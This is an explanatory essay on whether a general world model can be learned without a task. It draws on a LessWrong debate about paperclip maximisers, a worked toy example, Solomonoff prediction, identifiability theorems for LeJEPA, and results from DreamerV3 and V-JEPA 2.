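# Can a general world model be learned without task-specific goals?

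## What is a world model, and what does it mean to learn one without a task?

A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the system's actions. A chess program's world model is the rules of chess, which a programmer wrote. A kitchen robot has no such set of rules, so machine learning researchers train systems to build a model from video, text, sensor readings and the results of their own movements. Much of this training is aimed at a task, such as winning a game or driving a car, and the resulting model may cover only what that task needed. A general world model would also work for tasks that nobody had in mind during training.

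An argument from April 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, shows why it matters where a world model comes from. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, Stuart Armstrong had asked readers for evidence of Nick Bostrom's claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any motivation. The commenter cousin_it described a machine that goes through all its possible actions and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. It would need a lot of computing power and "enough knowledge about the outside world". Another commenter, Dmytry, asked how anyone would define such a goal for a machine that has senses but no "real-world paperclip counter readily given to it".

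In reply, cousin_it pointed to a construction from an earlier post, *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*. It is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. A computer made of these cells holds a description of the whole grid, including the computer itself. Its program searches for a proof that some output would fill the grid with as many copies as possible of a stable pattern, which stands in for the paperclip. When it finds the proof, it produces that output and halts.

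Eugine_Nier objected that this machine takes no input from its surroundings. cousin_it agreed, and said one could suppose that the first machine builds a second one that senses and modifies itself, but "this offloading of the whole problem to AI1 is not really satisfying". Vladimir Nesov was happy to let the machine build a successor with senses. Eugine_Nier then described the limitation more precisely, saying that the machine has "a completely accurate model of the world as input" and applies a very inefficient search to it. Nesov added a third machine, which the second would design from its own observations. Eugine_Nier replied that by then the argument that the result would be a paperclip maker was much weaker. Dmytry conceded that someone could hard-code a full understanding of the Game of Life and then define a goal on top of it, but said this would take an immense amount of manual work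 on things the AI ought to learn.

The objection does little damage to the claim that cousin_it was defending. If an accurate model exists, a search through it for paperclips is well defined, and so is a search for anything else. But the example assumes the part that would give a real machine most of its work. Take away the finished model and three questions remain. Can a system learn the model from experience when nobody has specified what the model is for? Must its designers encode objects such as paperclips beforehand, as Dmytry expected? And must an earlier capable learner supply the model, as cousin_it's first machine would have to do for its second? (Evolution and the human authors of training text are the obvious candidates for that role.)

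No learner can start from nothing. A commenter on *Imagine a world where minds run on physics* pointed out that a machine always interprets its observations by some procedure it already has, so two machines with different starting theories can draw different conclusions from the same data. The dispute is over what a designer must supply and how much.

### Two uses of one term

Craik (1943) proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise. Such a model can look nothing like the thing it models, as with a tide predictor made of pulleys, as long as it works the same way in the respects that matter.

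Early AI researchers built such models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a tabletop, and says handcrafted models could not handle more realistic settings. Neural networks revived the idea because they can learn an approximation of their environment from data. Researchers still disagree about what the model should represent, how accurately, and how much of it is innate.

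Researchers use the term "world model" for two different things. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding World or Predicting Future*, divide the literature into work on internal representations, which help a system understand the present state of the world, and work on predicting future states. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats understanding as primary and prediction as a means to it. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as both a compact representation of the environment and a prediction of how it may evolve. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points to a further ambiguity. Some authors mean an explicit model that a planner can run forward step by step, while others mean predictive regularities somewhere inside a network that has no separate part for them.

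A machine that has to choose actions must be able to predict their effects. It can represent the present by knowing that a paperclip lies in the middle of a desk, but to plan what to do, it must also predict, for example, that a magnet will drag the clip along. Prediction needs a starting point, so a working predictor contains some representation of the present, but a representation need not contain a predictor.

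### A desk with one paperclip

In a toy example, a desk has five cells in a row. A magnet hangs over one cell, a paperclip lies in one cell, and the magnet is on or off. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here, that means the magnet's cell, the paperclip's cell and whether the magnet is on, so there are 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 states. An *action* is something the learner can do. Here, it can move the magnet one cell left, move it one cell right, or flip the magnet's on/off switch. With three actions in each of 50 states, there are 150 state-action pairs.

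The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Mathematicians write it p(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state, a the action and s′ the next state. On the desk the magnet stays put if it tries to move past either end. When it is off, it passes over the clip without effect. When it is on and hangs over the clip, a move drags the clip along nine times in ten and leaves it behind one time in ten. A few rows of the full table look like this:

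| Magnet, clip, switch | Action | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, off | right | 3, 4, off | 1 |
| 3, 3, off | switch | 3, 3, on | 1 |
| 3, 3, on | right | 4, 4, on | 0.9 |
| 3, 3, on | right | 4, 3, on | 0.1 |

Chance affects the outcome of only eight of the 150 pairs, four drags to the right and four to the left.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. For the desk, it could be a list of 50 entries, one action per state. A *reward* is a number that training pushes the agent to maximise, and it usually encodes a task. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error on such a number. Ding and colleagues count the reward function as part of the world model, alongside the transition function. That is reasonable when the task is fixed, but a model learned without a task has to exclude the reward, because the reward specifies the task.

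### Filling in the table before there is a goal

A learner can fill in the table by acting at random. Each time it takes action a in state s, it records the next state, and its estimate of p(s′ | s, a) is the share of those trials that ended in s′. With n trials, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the drag, with p = 0.9 and 100 trials, the standard error is √(0.09/100) = 0.03. Most estimates will fall between 0.84 and 0.96, and halving the error takes 400 trials. Trying each state-action pair 100 times takes 15,000 actions. The total would be higher with random actions, because the learner would visit some states more than others and need extra steps to reach 100 trials of the rarer pairs.

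So far the learner has no *task-specific goal*, meaning an objective that specifies a particular outcome in the world, such as having more paperclips or having this one in cell five. It does have a training objective, which is to minimise a prediction loss. Counting outcomes does this by producing the table under which the recorded data are most probable. This is a form of *self-supervised learning*, in which the system learns to predict parts of its data from other parts. Here the recorded next states serve as the prediction targets in place of human labels. A curiosity signal, which rewards informative experience, is also an objective that doesn't specify where the clip should be.

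Even without a task, the choice of loss affects what kind of world the model describes. Ding and colleagues describe two common losses for learning a transition function: the squared error of each one-step prediction, and the gap between the true and learned probability distributions over next states. Suppose the magnet drags the clip rightwards from cell three, and the clip moves to cell four with probability 0.9 and otherwise stays where it is. A model that outputs a single number for the clip's next position, and trains on squared error, will learn to predict the average, 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 3.9, where the clip never lies. A model that outputs probabilities can represent both possible outcomes.

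Still, the two kinds of objective differ. While the learner acts at random, lowering the prediction loss changes the table but doesn't affect where the clip ends up. A reward for "clip in cell five" would change the learner's behaviour, and therefore the data it collects.

### Adding the goal afterwards

Now someone adds the goal of having the clip in cell five. *Planning* means using the model to compare courses of action before taking any. In Ding and colleagues' general formulation, a planner looks for the sequence of actions with the highest expected total reward over some number of future steps, using the learned transition function to compute that expectation.

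For the desk it is simplest to count actions. Let V(s) be the smallest expected number of actions that will bring the clip to cell five from state s. V is zero when the clip is already there. In every other state

V(s) = 1 + min over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

which is one action now, plus the expected remainder after the best choice. Take the magnet switched on, over the clip, in cell four. A move to the right finishes the job with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 the magnet arrives in cell five alone and has to go back one cell before the next attempt. So V = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + V), which gives V = 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22 actions for each cell of dragging. If the magnet starts in cell one, switched off, with the clip in cell three, the best plan is two moves right, a flip of the switch, and two cells of dragging. The expected cost is 3 + 2 × 1.22, about 5.4 actions.

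The learner works with estimates, but a model whose numbers are slightly wrong can still be good enough to plan with. If the learner had estimated the drag probability at 0.87, one standard error too low, it would have forecast 5.6 actions and chosen the same moves.

Then the goal changes to "clip in cell one". The planner runs again on the same 150 pairs and finds a plan to move right twice, flip the switch, and drag the clip two cells left. The learner does not have to relearn any rows. Oh describes this reuse as the main attraction of world models. An agent that learns only a policy from reward has to start from scratch when the task changes, whereas a model of the dynamics can be reused for new goals.

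Random experience matters here as well, because the best policy for cell five never drags the clip to the left. A learner that gathered data only by following that policy would never try the four leftward drags that the second goal depends on.

The desk example is also relevant to two doubts that commenters raised in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. Wei Dai thought it unsafe to assume that anyone can build AI around a generic optimiser that accepts a wide range of objectives. The desk planner is a tiny optimiser of this kind, but it provides little evidence about whether the design is practical at scale. Dmytry argued that an AI that starts out ignorant cannot begin with a goal like paperclip maximisation, because the goal requires an accurate model of the world. The desk example avoids this timing problem because the model is learned before the goal is given, but it doesn't show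 how to specify the goal so that it refers to paperclips in the learned model.

### What the desk takes for granted

Whoever set up the desk chose its *ontology*, the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. The learner received magnet, clip, cells and switch as ready-made columns and had to discover only how they change, which is why "clip in cell five" was easy to state. If the learner had only a camera image, the clip's position would be a *latent variable*, a quantity that must be inferred rather than observed directly. The model would also have its own latent variables, the numbers in its internal code, but none would be labeled "clip". Finding the clip in a model learned from pixels is a separate problem from learning the model.

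The table is also tiny. With ten distinguishable clips instead of one, the desk has 5 × 5¹⁰ × 2 states, about 98 million, and no learner will try every pair a hundred times. It has to generalise to situations it has not met, and the data alone do not determine how.

Modern systems therefore replace the table with neural networks. Oh describes a common design with four components. An encoder compresses each observation into a short latent state. A recurrent state carries information from earlier observations and actions, so the system can keep track of things currently out of view. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, usually as a probability distribution, and a decoder turns latent states back into predicted observations. To simulate a future, the system encodes the current observation once, then repeatedly applies the dynamics model to its own predictions, with a chosen action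 at each step.

Oh describes a compact state that keeps "task-relevant structure" and drops irrelevant detail. A learner without a task can't use a task to decide what is relevant. If its only objective is to predict, it keeps whatever helps prediction and can drop the rest, even if someone will later care about it. For example, it might lose a small paperclip on a large, busy desk, because the paperclip contributes very little to the error of a predicted image.

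## Can prediction alone recover how the world works?

The desk learner had a table small enough to fill in, with columns someone had already labelled. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described a predictor that needs neither advantage. No computer can run it, but it shows how far prediction could take a learner with unlimited computing power and almost no built-in knowledge.

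### An ideal predictor

Solomonoff's predictor reads a string of bits and gives a probability for the next one. The string could be a camera recording of the desk, with every pixel written in zeros and ones. The predictor's input doesn't include the fact that the bits come from a camera.

The predictor's hypotheses are computer programs. They run on a *reference machine*, a computer chosen in advance that can run any program. The predictor considers every program whose output begins with the data so far. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the total weight of the programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all remaining programs. When the bit arrives, the predictor discards the programs that failed to print it and repeats the calculation.

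Suppose only two programs fit the data. A 10-bit program prints 1 next and a 12-bit program prints 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the predictor gives 1 a probability of 0.8. In reality infinitely many programs fit any finite string x, and their total weight is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output starts with x.

Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains the weights with coin flips. If someone feeds random bits to the machine, the chance that the first ℓ bits spell out one particular program is 2^(−ℓ). M(x) is therefore the chance that random input makes the machine print x. (The sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of another program.)

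Many processes involve chance. A short program can compute the probabilities of when the magnet will lose the clip, but it can't print the exact moments. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that a weighted average over programs that compute probabilities, with the same preference for short ones, gives the same predictor up to a constant factor. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a process μ, written K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

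Marcus Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, credits Solomonoff with the first bound on this predictor's errors. The error at each step is the gap between the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 and the true probability. For binary data, the bound is

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

plus a constant that does not depend on the process. Take a process whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.347, the squared errors add up to at most about 347, leaving the constant aside, even if the sequence never ends. Over the first million predictions the average squared error is at most 0.00035, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) also has the factor of one half. Rathmanner and Hutter's version has no half, because they count the error on the probability of a 0 as well as of a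 1, and it would give 693 here.

The bound follows from the weight of 2^(−K) that the true process has in the weighted average. Because of this weight, the average gives any record at least 2^(−K) times its true probability, so the base-2 logarithm of the true probability over the predicted one is at most K. On average, that logarithm is the predictor's extra *log loss*, where log loss is −log₂ of the probability that a predictor gave to what then happened. The extra log loss is a sum of one contribution per step, and the squared error at each step is at most ln 2 / 2 times that step's contribution. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

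This requires no task and no built-in knowledge of magnets, clips or cells. The only assumption about the world is that some program can compute its probabilities, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that every known physical system meets this condition, given a source of random bits. The bound also prevents an unlimited predictor from leaving a small paperclip out of its model forever. If ignoring the clip repeatedly caused an error of fixed size, however tiny, the total error would grow without limit, which the bound rules out.

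### Where the ideal falls short

The sum over programs is infinite, and no general method can determine whether a program that is still running will ever print the data. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that the predictions are nonetheless *limit computable*. This means that an algorithm can produce a series of preliminary answers that converge on the right one. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares it to a procedure that someone can stop at any time for a provisional answer. The user never learns how close the provisional answer is. (AIXI, an agent that adds planning to this kind of prediction, is not even limit computable by default, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).)

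A trained neural network can approximate such a predictor. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) start from the known result that a network trained on sequences from many environments predicts like a weighted mixture of those environments if it reaches the lowest possible average log loss. If simple environments have suitably large weights, this mixture is Solomonoff's predictor. Real training does not reach the lowest loss. Li and Teng prove that if the loss is η bits above the minimum, the total squared error in an environment of complexity K can be as large as K + η × 2^K, up to constant factors. Averaged over environments according to their weights, however, the extra error is only of order η.

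Their construction shows how both can be true. Suppose an opening stretch of data has a one-in-a-million chance under the mixture, and the network makes coin-flip guesses for the next 10,000 predictions. The average log loss rises by at most 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 bits, too little to notice in training. But in an environment that always begins this way, the network makes 10,000 useless predictions in a row.

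A low training loss is therefore weak evidence about rare situations. Li and Teng also show that if no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the extra error is at most of order log C + Cη. They argue that this supports adding synthetic data on important but rare kinds of problem. That seems right, but whoever selects the important kinds needs some idea of what the model is for. So the choice of data reflects some knowledge of the task, even though the training objective doesn't specify one.

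A designer must also supply the reference machine, which acts as an *inductive bias*, meaning it makes a learner prefer some explanations over others before it sees data. For any string, however complicated, some machine has a one-bit program that prints it. Switching machines changes the complexity of a process by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets one machine run the other's programs. A 500-bit interpreter would raise the error bound by at most 173. That increase hardly matters over a lifetime of data, but if a learner must act after ten observations, the choice of machine could determine most of its predictions. Rathmanner and Hutter want to allow only "natural" machines, which have short interpreters for one another. They concede that nobody has rigorously defined "natural" and that choosing the most natural machine as the standard would be circular.

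The bound also limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A process can follow a simple pattern for years and then switch to a complicated one, and the predictor may make most of its mistakes after the switch. The bound does not cover actions the learner never takes, so if the learner never drags left, its predictions about leftward drags can stay wrong forever without adding to the total error.

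To use a learned model to get the clip into cell five, someone has to know whether the model's quantities match real ones, such as the clip's position. Even a perfect forecast would not reveal this, because it is an average over infinitely many programs, with no single model to inspect. One program may track the clip's position, while another predicts the same bits from quantities no person would recognise.

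### When a code matches the world

*Identifiability* is a guarantee that learning recovers the world's true latent variables, up to a stated ambiguity. When a camera points at the desk, an unknown process turns the positions of the magnet and the clip into an image, and an encoder turns the image into a code. If these positions are identifiable, training must produce a code that matches them, apart from some harmless difference such as the order in which they appear.

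Without further assumptions, prediction is not guaranteed to recover how the world works. Researchers first met this problem in independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent sources from a mixture of them. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) illustrates it with two independent latent variables that each follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. The paper then rotates every point around the centre by half a turn for each unit of distance from the centre. The point (0.5, 0) moves to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0), and (2, 0) makes a full turn and returns to where it began.

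The twisted cloud has exactly the same distribution as the original. It is still round, and its two coordinates are still independent and Gaussian. A learner given only separate snapshots can't determine which pair of coordinates is real, however many snapshots it collects.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that learning a *disentangled* code from unlabelled data is impossible without inductive biases on both the model and the data. A code is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one factor of the world, such as position or colour, and ignores the others. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains why the biases are needed. For any world with two or more independent factors, a second world with different factors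 produces the same data, and changing any one factor of the original world changes all the factors of the second. A code that is disentangled for one world is therefore entangled for the other.

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments on existing methods. The methods enforced the properties their losses encouraged, but the researchers apparently could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. More disentangled codes also did not seem to reduce the amount of data needed for later tasks, which raises some doubt about how much an entangled code hurts a practical system.

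This is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, because both worlds predict the same data and even perfect prediction can't distinguish them. But the theorem assumes that the data are unordered snapshots, and a learner that watches a world also sees the order of events. In the twisted cloud, that order can distinguish the original coordinates from the twisted ones. If the true state moves by 0.1, from (2, 0) to (2.1, 0), the twisted coordinates move by about 0.65. A learner that favors codes in which successive views stay close together would choose the original coordinates.

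### Why slow codes can be true codes

Klindt and colleagues formalise this preference in a theorem about LeJEPA, a training method that Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025. LeJEPA belongs to the family of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict codes rather than pixels. It trains an encoder on pairs of related views, such as two frames from a video. Its objective has two parts. The *alignment* part minimises the average squared distance between the codes of the two views. On its own, this would produce an encoder that gives every image the same code, because the distance would then be zero. The other part prevents this by pushing the distribution of codes over all images towards a standard Gaussian, which has variance 1 in every direction.

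The theory makes three assumptions about the world. The latent variables are independent of each other, both in their values and in how they change. Their overall distribution stays the same over time. And each variable's next value is some function of its present value plus independent noise. For the main result, Klindt and colleagues add that the variables are Gaussian and that each changes by the rule

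z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where z is the present value, z′ is the next one, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between them. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1. All the variables share the same ρ.

Since every number in the code has variance 1, the squared distance between the two views is 2 minus twice their correlation. Minimising distance is therefore the same as maximising correlation. A feature equal to z itself has correlation ρ between views. For a quadratic feature such as z² − 1, the expected next value is ρ²(z² − 1), because squaring z′ squares the factor ρ and the noise only adds a constant. Its correlation is therefore ρ², which is smaller. A cubic feature has ρ³, and so on. (The exact features are the Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian.) A feature that mixes them has correlation

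w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of its variance that are linear, quadratic and so on.

When ρ = 0.9, a feature that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, while a purely linear feature has a correlation of 0.9. Any nonlinear distortion lowers the correlation in this way, so the best code is linear.

Klindt and colleagues prove four theorems. The main one is that, in the Gaussian world, the loss is at its minimum only when the code is a rotation or mirror image of the true latent variables. The code then also changes by the same rule as those variables. The rotation is left undetermined, however, so the code can mix the variables. If the desk had two such variables, one for the magnet's position and one for the clip's, the code might hold their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. A linear formula could recover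 both positions, but no single number in the code would give the clip's position.

Another theorem shows that, under the three general assumptions, every best code is linear in the latent variables only if those variables are Gaussian. For other distributions, the most slowly changing feature of a variable keeps the order of its values but distorts their spacing. In ordinary linear ICA, by contrast, separation fails only when the sources are Gaussian.

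No real training run reaches the exact minimum, so a further theorem bounds the error of a code that comes close. Let δ be the excess alignment loss and ε the amount by which the code's variances and covariances miss their targets. With D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)), the squared distance between the code and some rotation of the truth is at most D + (ε + D)². In the example above, the linear feature has a loss of 0.2 and the mixed one 0.236, so δ = 0.036 and D = 0.036 / 0.18 = 0.2, which is exactly the mixed feature's quadratic share. With ε = 0 the bound is 0.24, and the actual squared distance is about 0.21. The bound becomes looser when the frames are too close together. At ρ = 0.99 the denominator falls from 0.18 to 0.0198, so the same excess loss allows a D about nine times as large.

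The planning theorem applies when the code is an exact rotation of the true state and rotating the state doesn't change the cost of a plan. Planning in the code then gives the same best actions and the same expected cost as planning with the true variables. Distance to a goal meets the cost condition if the goal rotates along with the state, as it does when the planner uses the same encoder on a picture of the goal. A cost that depends on one true variable, such as the clip's position, doesn't carry over until someone works out which direction in the code corresponds to that variable.

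The researchers checked their proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, although they assumed some standard results without proof. They also tested the main theorem in simulated worlds that fit its assumptions. LeJEPA untwisted the spiral and recovered up to 2,048 latent variables almost perfectly. At 4,096 it failed until they raised the number of examples per training step from 256 to 1,024. In these large tests, the encoder's architecture matched the process that had scrambled the variables, so the results show that training can find the right code when the network can represent it.

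### A simulated arm with two joints

A harder test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a shoulder and a wrist. The two joint angles were the latent variables, and the encoder received only 64-by-64-pixel images. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on two kinds of data. For the first, they drew the angles from a Gaussian distribution that favoured neither joint and changed them according to the rule in the theorem. The second consisted of recordings of 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm towards goals.

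The researchers measured success with R², the share of variance that a linear fit explains. A value of 1 is perfect, and a value below 0 on new data is worse than guessing the average. With the Gaussian data, the fit from the true angles to the code reached an R² of 0.95 when ρ was 0.9 or higher, and 0.67 when ρ was 0.3. With the recordings, R² never exceeded 0.5 at any gap between frames they chose. It was negative at gaps of one and two frames, which fits the warning about frames that are too similar.

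The recordings preserved the information about the joints, and the code contained a good deal of information about both angles, along with a lot of distortion. A linear function of the angles explained only half of the code's variance (R² of 0.5). At a gap of eight frames, a linear function of the same code recovered the shoulder angle with an R² of 0.80 and the wrist angle with an R² of 0.78.

Several assumptions failed at once, so it is hard to tell which one hurt the results. The policy kept the wrist mostly near two positions, so its angles were far from Gaussian. The shoulder often turned past a half-turn, where the angle wraps around. The joints also changed at different rates. In addition, the researchers scored all the encoders on images with Gaussian angles. Encoders trained on recordings therefore faced unfamiliar poses, which may account for some of the gap.

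Their two-variable simulations test the effect of the latent distribution more cleanly, because only its shape varies. Linear recovery was best for the Gaussian, as expected from the uniqueness theorem. LeJEPA still did well over a fairly wide range of other shapes, so a moderate departure from the Gaussian doesn't necessarily ruin the code.

A more specific problem arises when variables change at different rates. Suppose a slow variable has a correlation of 0.95 between views and a fast one has 0.90. The square of the slow variable then has a correlation of 0.95² = 0.9025, slightly more than the fast variable itself. An encoder that can store only two numbers will therefore do better by storing the slow variable and its square than by storing both variables. Klindt and colleagues saw this happen in simulation. The correlations of a paperclip that rarely moves and a magnet that moves often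 would differ by far more than in this example.

They also used the arm to test planning. They drew a straight line in the code between a starting image and a goal image, then looked up the arm positions along it. Over 30 random pairs, the paths from the encoder trained on Gaussian data were statistically indistinguishable from paths planned with the true angles. The encoder trained on recordings produced longer, curved paths.

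This is some of the best evidence that data gathered for a task can produce a worse general model of the same physical system. Klindt and colleagues recommend exploration that resembles a random walk with no preferred direction, although a real robot can't jump to arbitrary joint angles as their simulated one could.

The independence assumption looks like the most serious limit for a general world model. When the magnet on the desk is switched on and over the clip, the two move together, so their changes are not independent. Such interactions are much of what a world model is supposed to capture. The on/off switch also violates the assumption that variables are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues reply that the variables that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend towards a Gaussian, but they call this an argument, not evidence. They leave open the question of dependent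 variables.

The theorems also assume that the code has exactly as many numbers as the world has latent variables. In a simulation with eight variables, a smaller code recovered some of them well and the rest poorly.

The guarantee covers the state but not the effects of actions. An encoder could recover the positions of the magnet and the clip perfectly even if the system using it has never learned that switching the magnet on lets it drag the clip. That system would still have to learn the transition function from data, and the theorems do not prove that it will. They do show that an encoder that only rotates the state makes this no harder in principle, since linear dynamics stay linear and Gaussian noise stays Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues expect a proof for actions to need a different condition, that the learner's actions push the latent variables in every direction.

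## What have systems trained without a task learned to do?

Working systems learn both the state of the world and the effects of actions from data, but no theorem establishes how well they will do. Their designers train the predictor to reconstruct the camera image, to predict a compressed code of the image, or to predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word or a video frame. This choice affects which details the model can lose and when someone has to supply a task.

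### Reconstructing the image

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on the model's predictions. The model has the same four parts as Oh's general design: an encoder, a recurrent memory, a dynamics predictor and a decoder. At each step, the dynamics predictor uses only the memory of earlier codes and actions to give probabilities for the next image's code. Then the image arrives, the encoder turns it into the actual code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code and the memory.

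Two parts of the loss pull against each other. The reconstruction error is smaller when the code holds more information about the image. The other part is the gap between the probabilities that the dynamics predictor gave to the codes and those of the encoder. Training closes this gap mainly by improving the predictor, but also, at a tenth of the weight, by making the encoder's codes easier to predict. An empty code would be perfectly predictable, so DreamerV3 stops penalising the gap once it falls below 1 nat. (If the predictor gave probability p to the code that occurred, the gap is −ln p, which is 1 nat when p is about 0.37.)

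The threshold can favor a wrong forecast. In the desk example, suppose the code records where the clip ends up after a drag, and everything else is predictable. A predictor that gives a successful drag its true probability of 0.9 has the minimum loss of 1 nat when the drag works and −ln 0.1 = 2.3 nats when it fails, an average of 1.13. A predictor that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 1 nat either way, so its average is lower even though its forecast is wrong. In a richer scene, other uncertain details could keep the total gap above 1 nat, and the distortion would then disappear.

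A model trained to reconstruct images also uses capacity on whatever fills them. Hafner and colleagues note that complex 3D scenes contain many details that are useless for control, while in some simple games a single pixel can matter. Earlier world models needed the two parts of the loss balanced differently for each kind of scene, so whoever set the balance supplied some knowledge of what mattered. DreamerV3 used one setting for more than 150 tasks.

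DreamerV3's training still involved tasks, because the model also learned to predict reward, and errors in that prediction shaped the code. On 14 tasks, the researchers tested what happened when they stopped either the reward-related errors or the reconstruction errors from changing the code. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction. This is good evidence that a model can learn a useful code with little help from the task, but a policy trained on reward had still gathered all the experience. In the video game Minecraft, for example, the agent earned rewards for items on the way to a diamond. Every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps, without using recordings of human play.

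### Predicting a code

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which doesn't have to reconstruct pixels, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid patches of each clip. An encoder turned the visible patches into codes, and a predictor used these to estimate the codes of the hidden patches. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produced the target codes from the full clip, and the loss was the absolute difference between the predicted and target codes.

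Because the targets are learned, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep the path of a moving object. The slowly updated copy is meant to prevent collapse, in which every input gets the same code. The Gaussian requirement in LeJEPA serves the same purpose. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) still lists collapse as a risk for these models, though a smaller one than for earlier approaches.

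Absolute error also favors the median outcome when a predictor must give one answer. Suppose the magnet drags the clip from cell three to cell four nine times in ten, and the clip otherwise stays put. Predicting cell four gives an average error of 0.1, compared with 0.18 for predicting the average position, 3.9. The model would therefore always predict a successful drag and would not represent the failures. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a variant that predicts probabilities, but its developers had tested it only in theory and on toy problems.

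V-JEPA 2 learned from video without labels, but people's ideas about how it would be used influenced the choice of data. The 22 million samples included YouTube tutorials, clips of people handling objects, and a million still images, in proportions that the researchers tuned by hand. From the largest source, a collection of general YouTube videos, they selected scenes that resembled the training sets of four human-activity datasets. They also tested the model on all four datasets. Training on the selected scenes instead of unselected YouTube video raised the average score on six classification tests by 1.4 points.

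### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

The video model could fill in missing parts of a clip, but it could not predict the effect of an action. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. For each frame, the network received the encoder's code for the image and seven numbers for the position, orientation and grip of the robot's hand. The change in those numbers between frames served as the action. The network learned to predict the code of the next frame, and to predict two steps ahead by using its own prediction as input.

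The recordings contained both successes and failures. The researchers used no reward and ignored the notes on what each operator was trying to do and whether it worked. But the data still came from people acting on purpose, which is very different from the random motion that suited Klindt and colleagues' theorem.

The system receives its task after training, as a photograph of the desired result. The encoder turns the photograph into a code, and the planner looks for an action whose predicted result has a similar code. In the timed tests, the planner sampled 800 candidate actions, kept the best, and sampled new candidates near them. After ten such rounds, the system carried out the chosen action, took a new picture and planned again. Each action took 16 seconds to compute and could move the hand at most about 13 centimetres.

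Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two labs that did not appear in Droid. This is *zero-shot control*, in which a system uses an existing world model to perform a new task before any interaction directed at that task. They compared the system with Octo, a policy trained to imitate more than a million robot recordings and then adapted to all of Droid. Each figure below is an average over ten trials in each lab.

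| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With only 20 trials, a success rate of 65% has a standard error of about 11 points, so the order of V-JEPA 2-AC's middling scores means little. But its lead over Octo on the cup is too large to be due to chance.

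The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, and planned with it in one of the labs. With Cosmos, the robot reached the target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. With V-JEPA 2-AC, it completed 80% of those tasks with the cup and 50% with the box. Cosmos needed four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many candidates. Planning with codes therefore takes much less computation, but the comparison doesn't establish how well Cosmos would plan with an equal number of candidates.

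People did more of the work than "zero-shot" may suggest. For pick-and-place, they divided the task into parts by giving the planner three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked toward these for a fixed four, ten and four steps, respectively. The researchers also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked, because the network had to infer from the image which way each command would move the arm.

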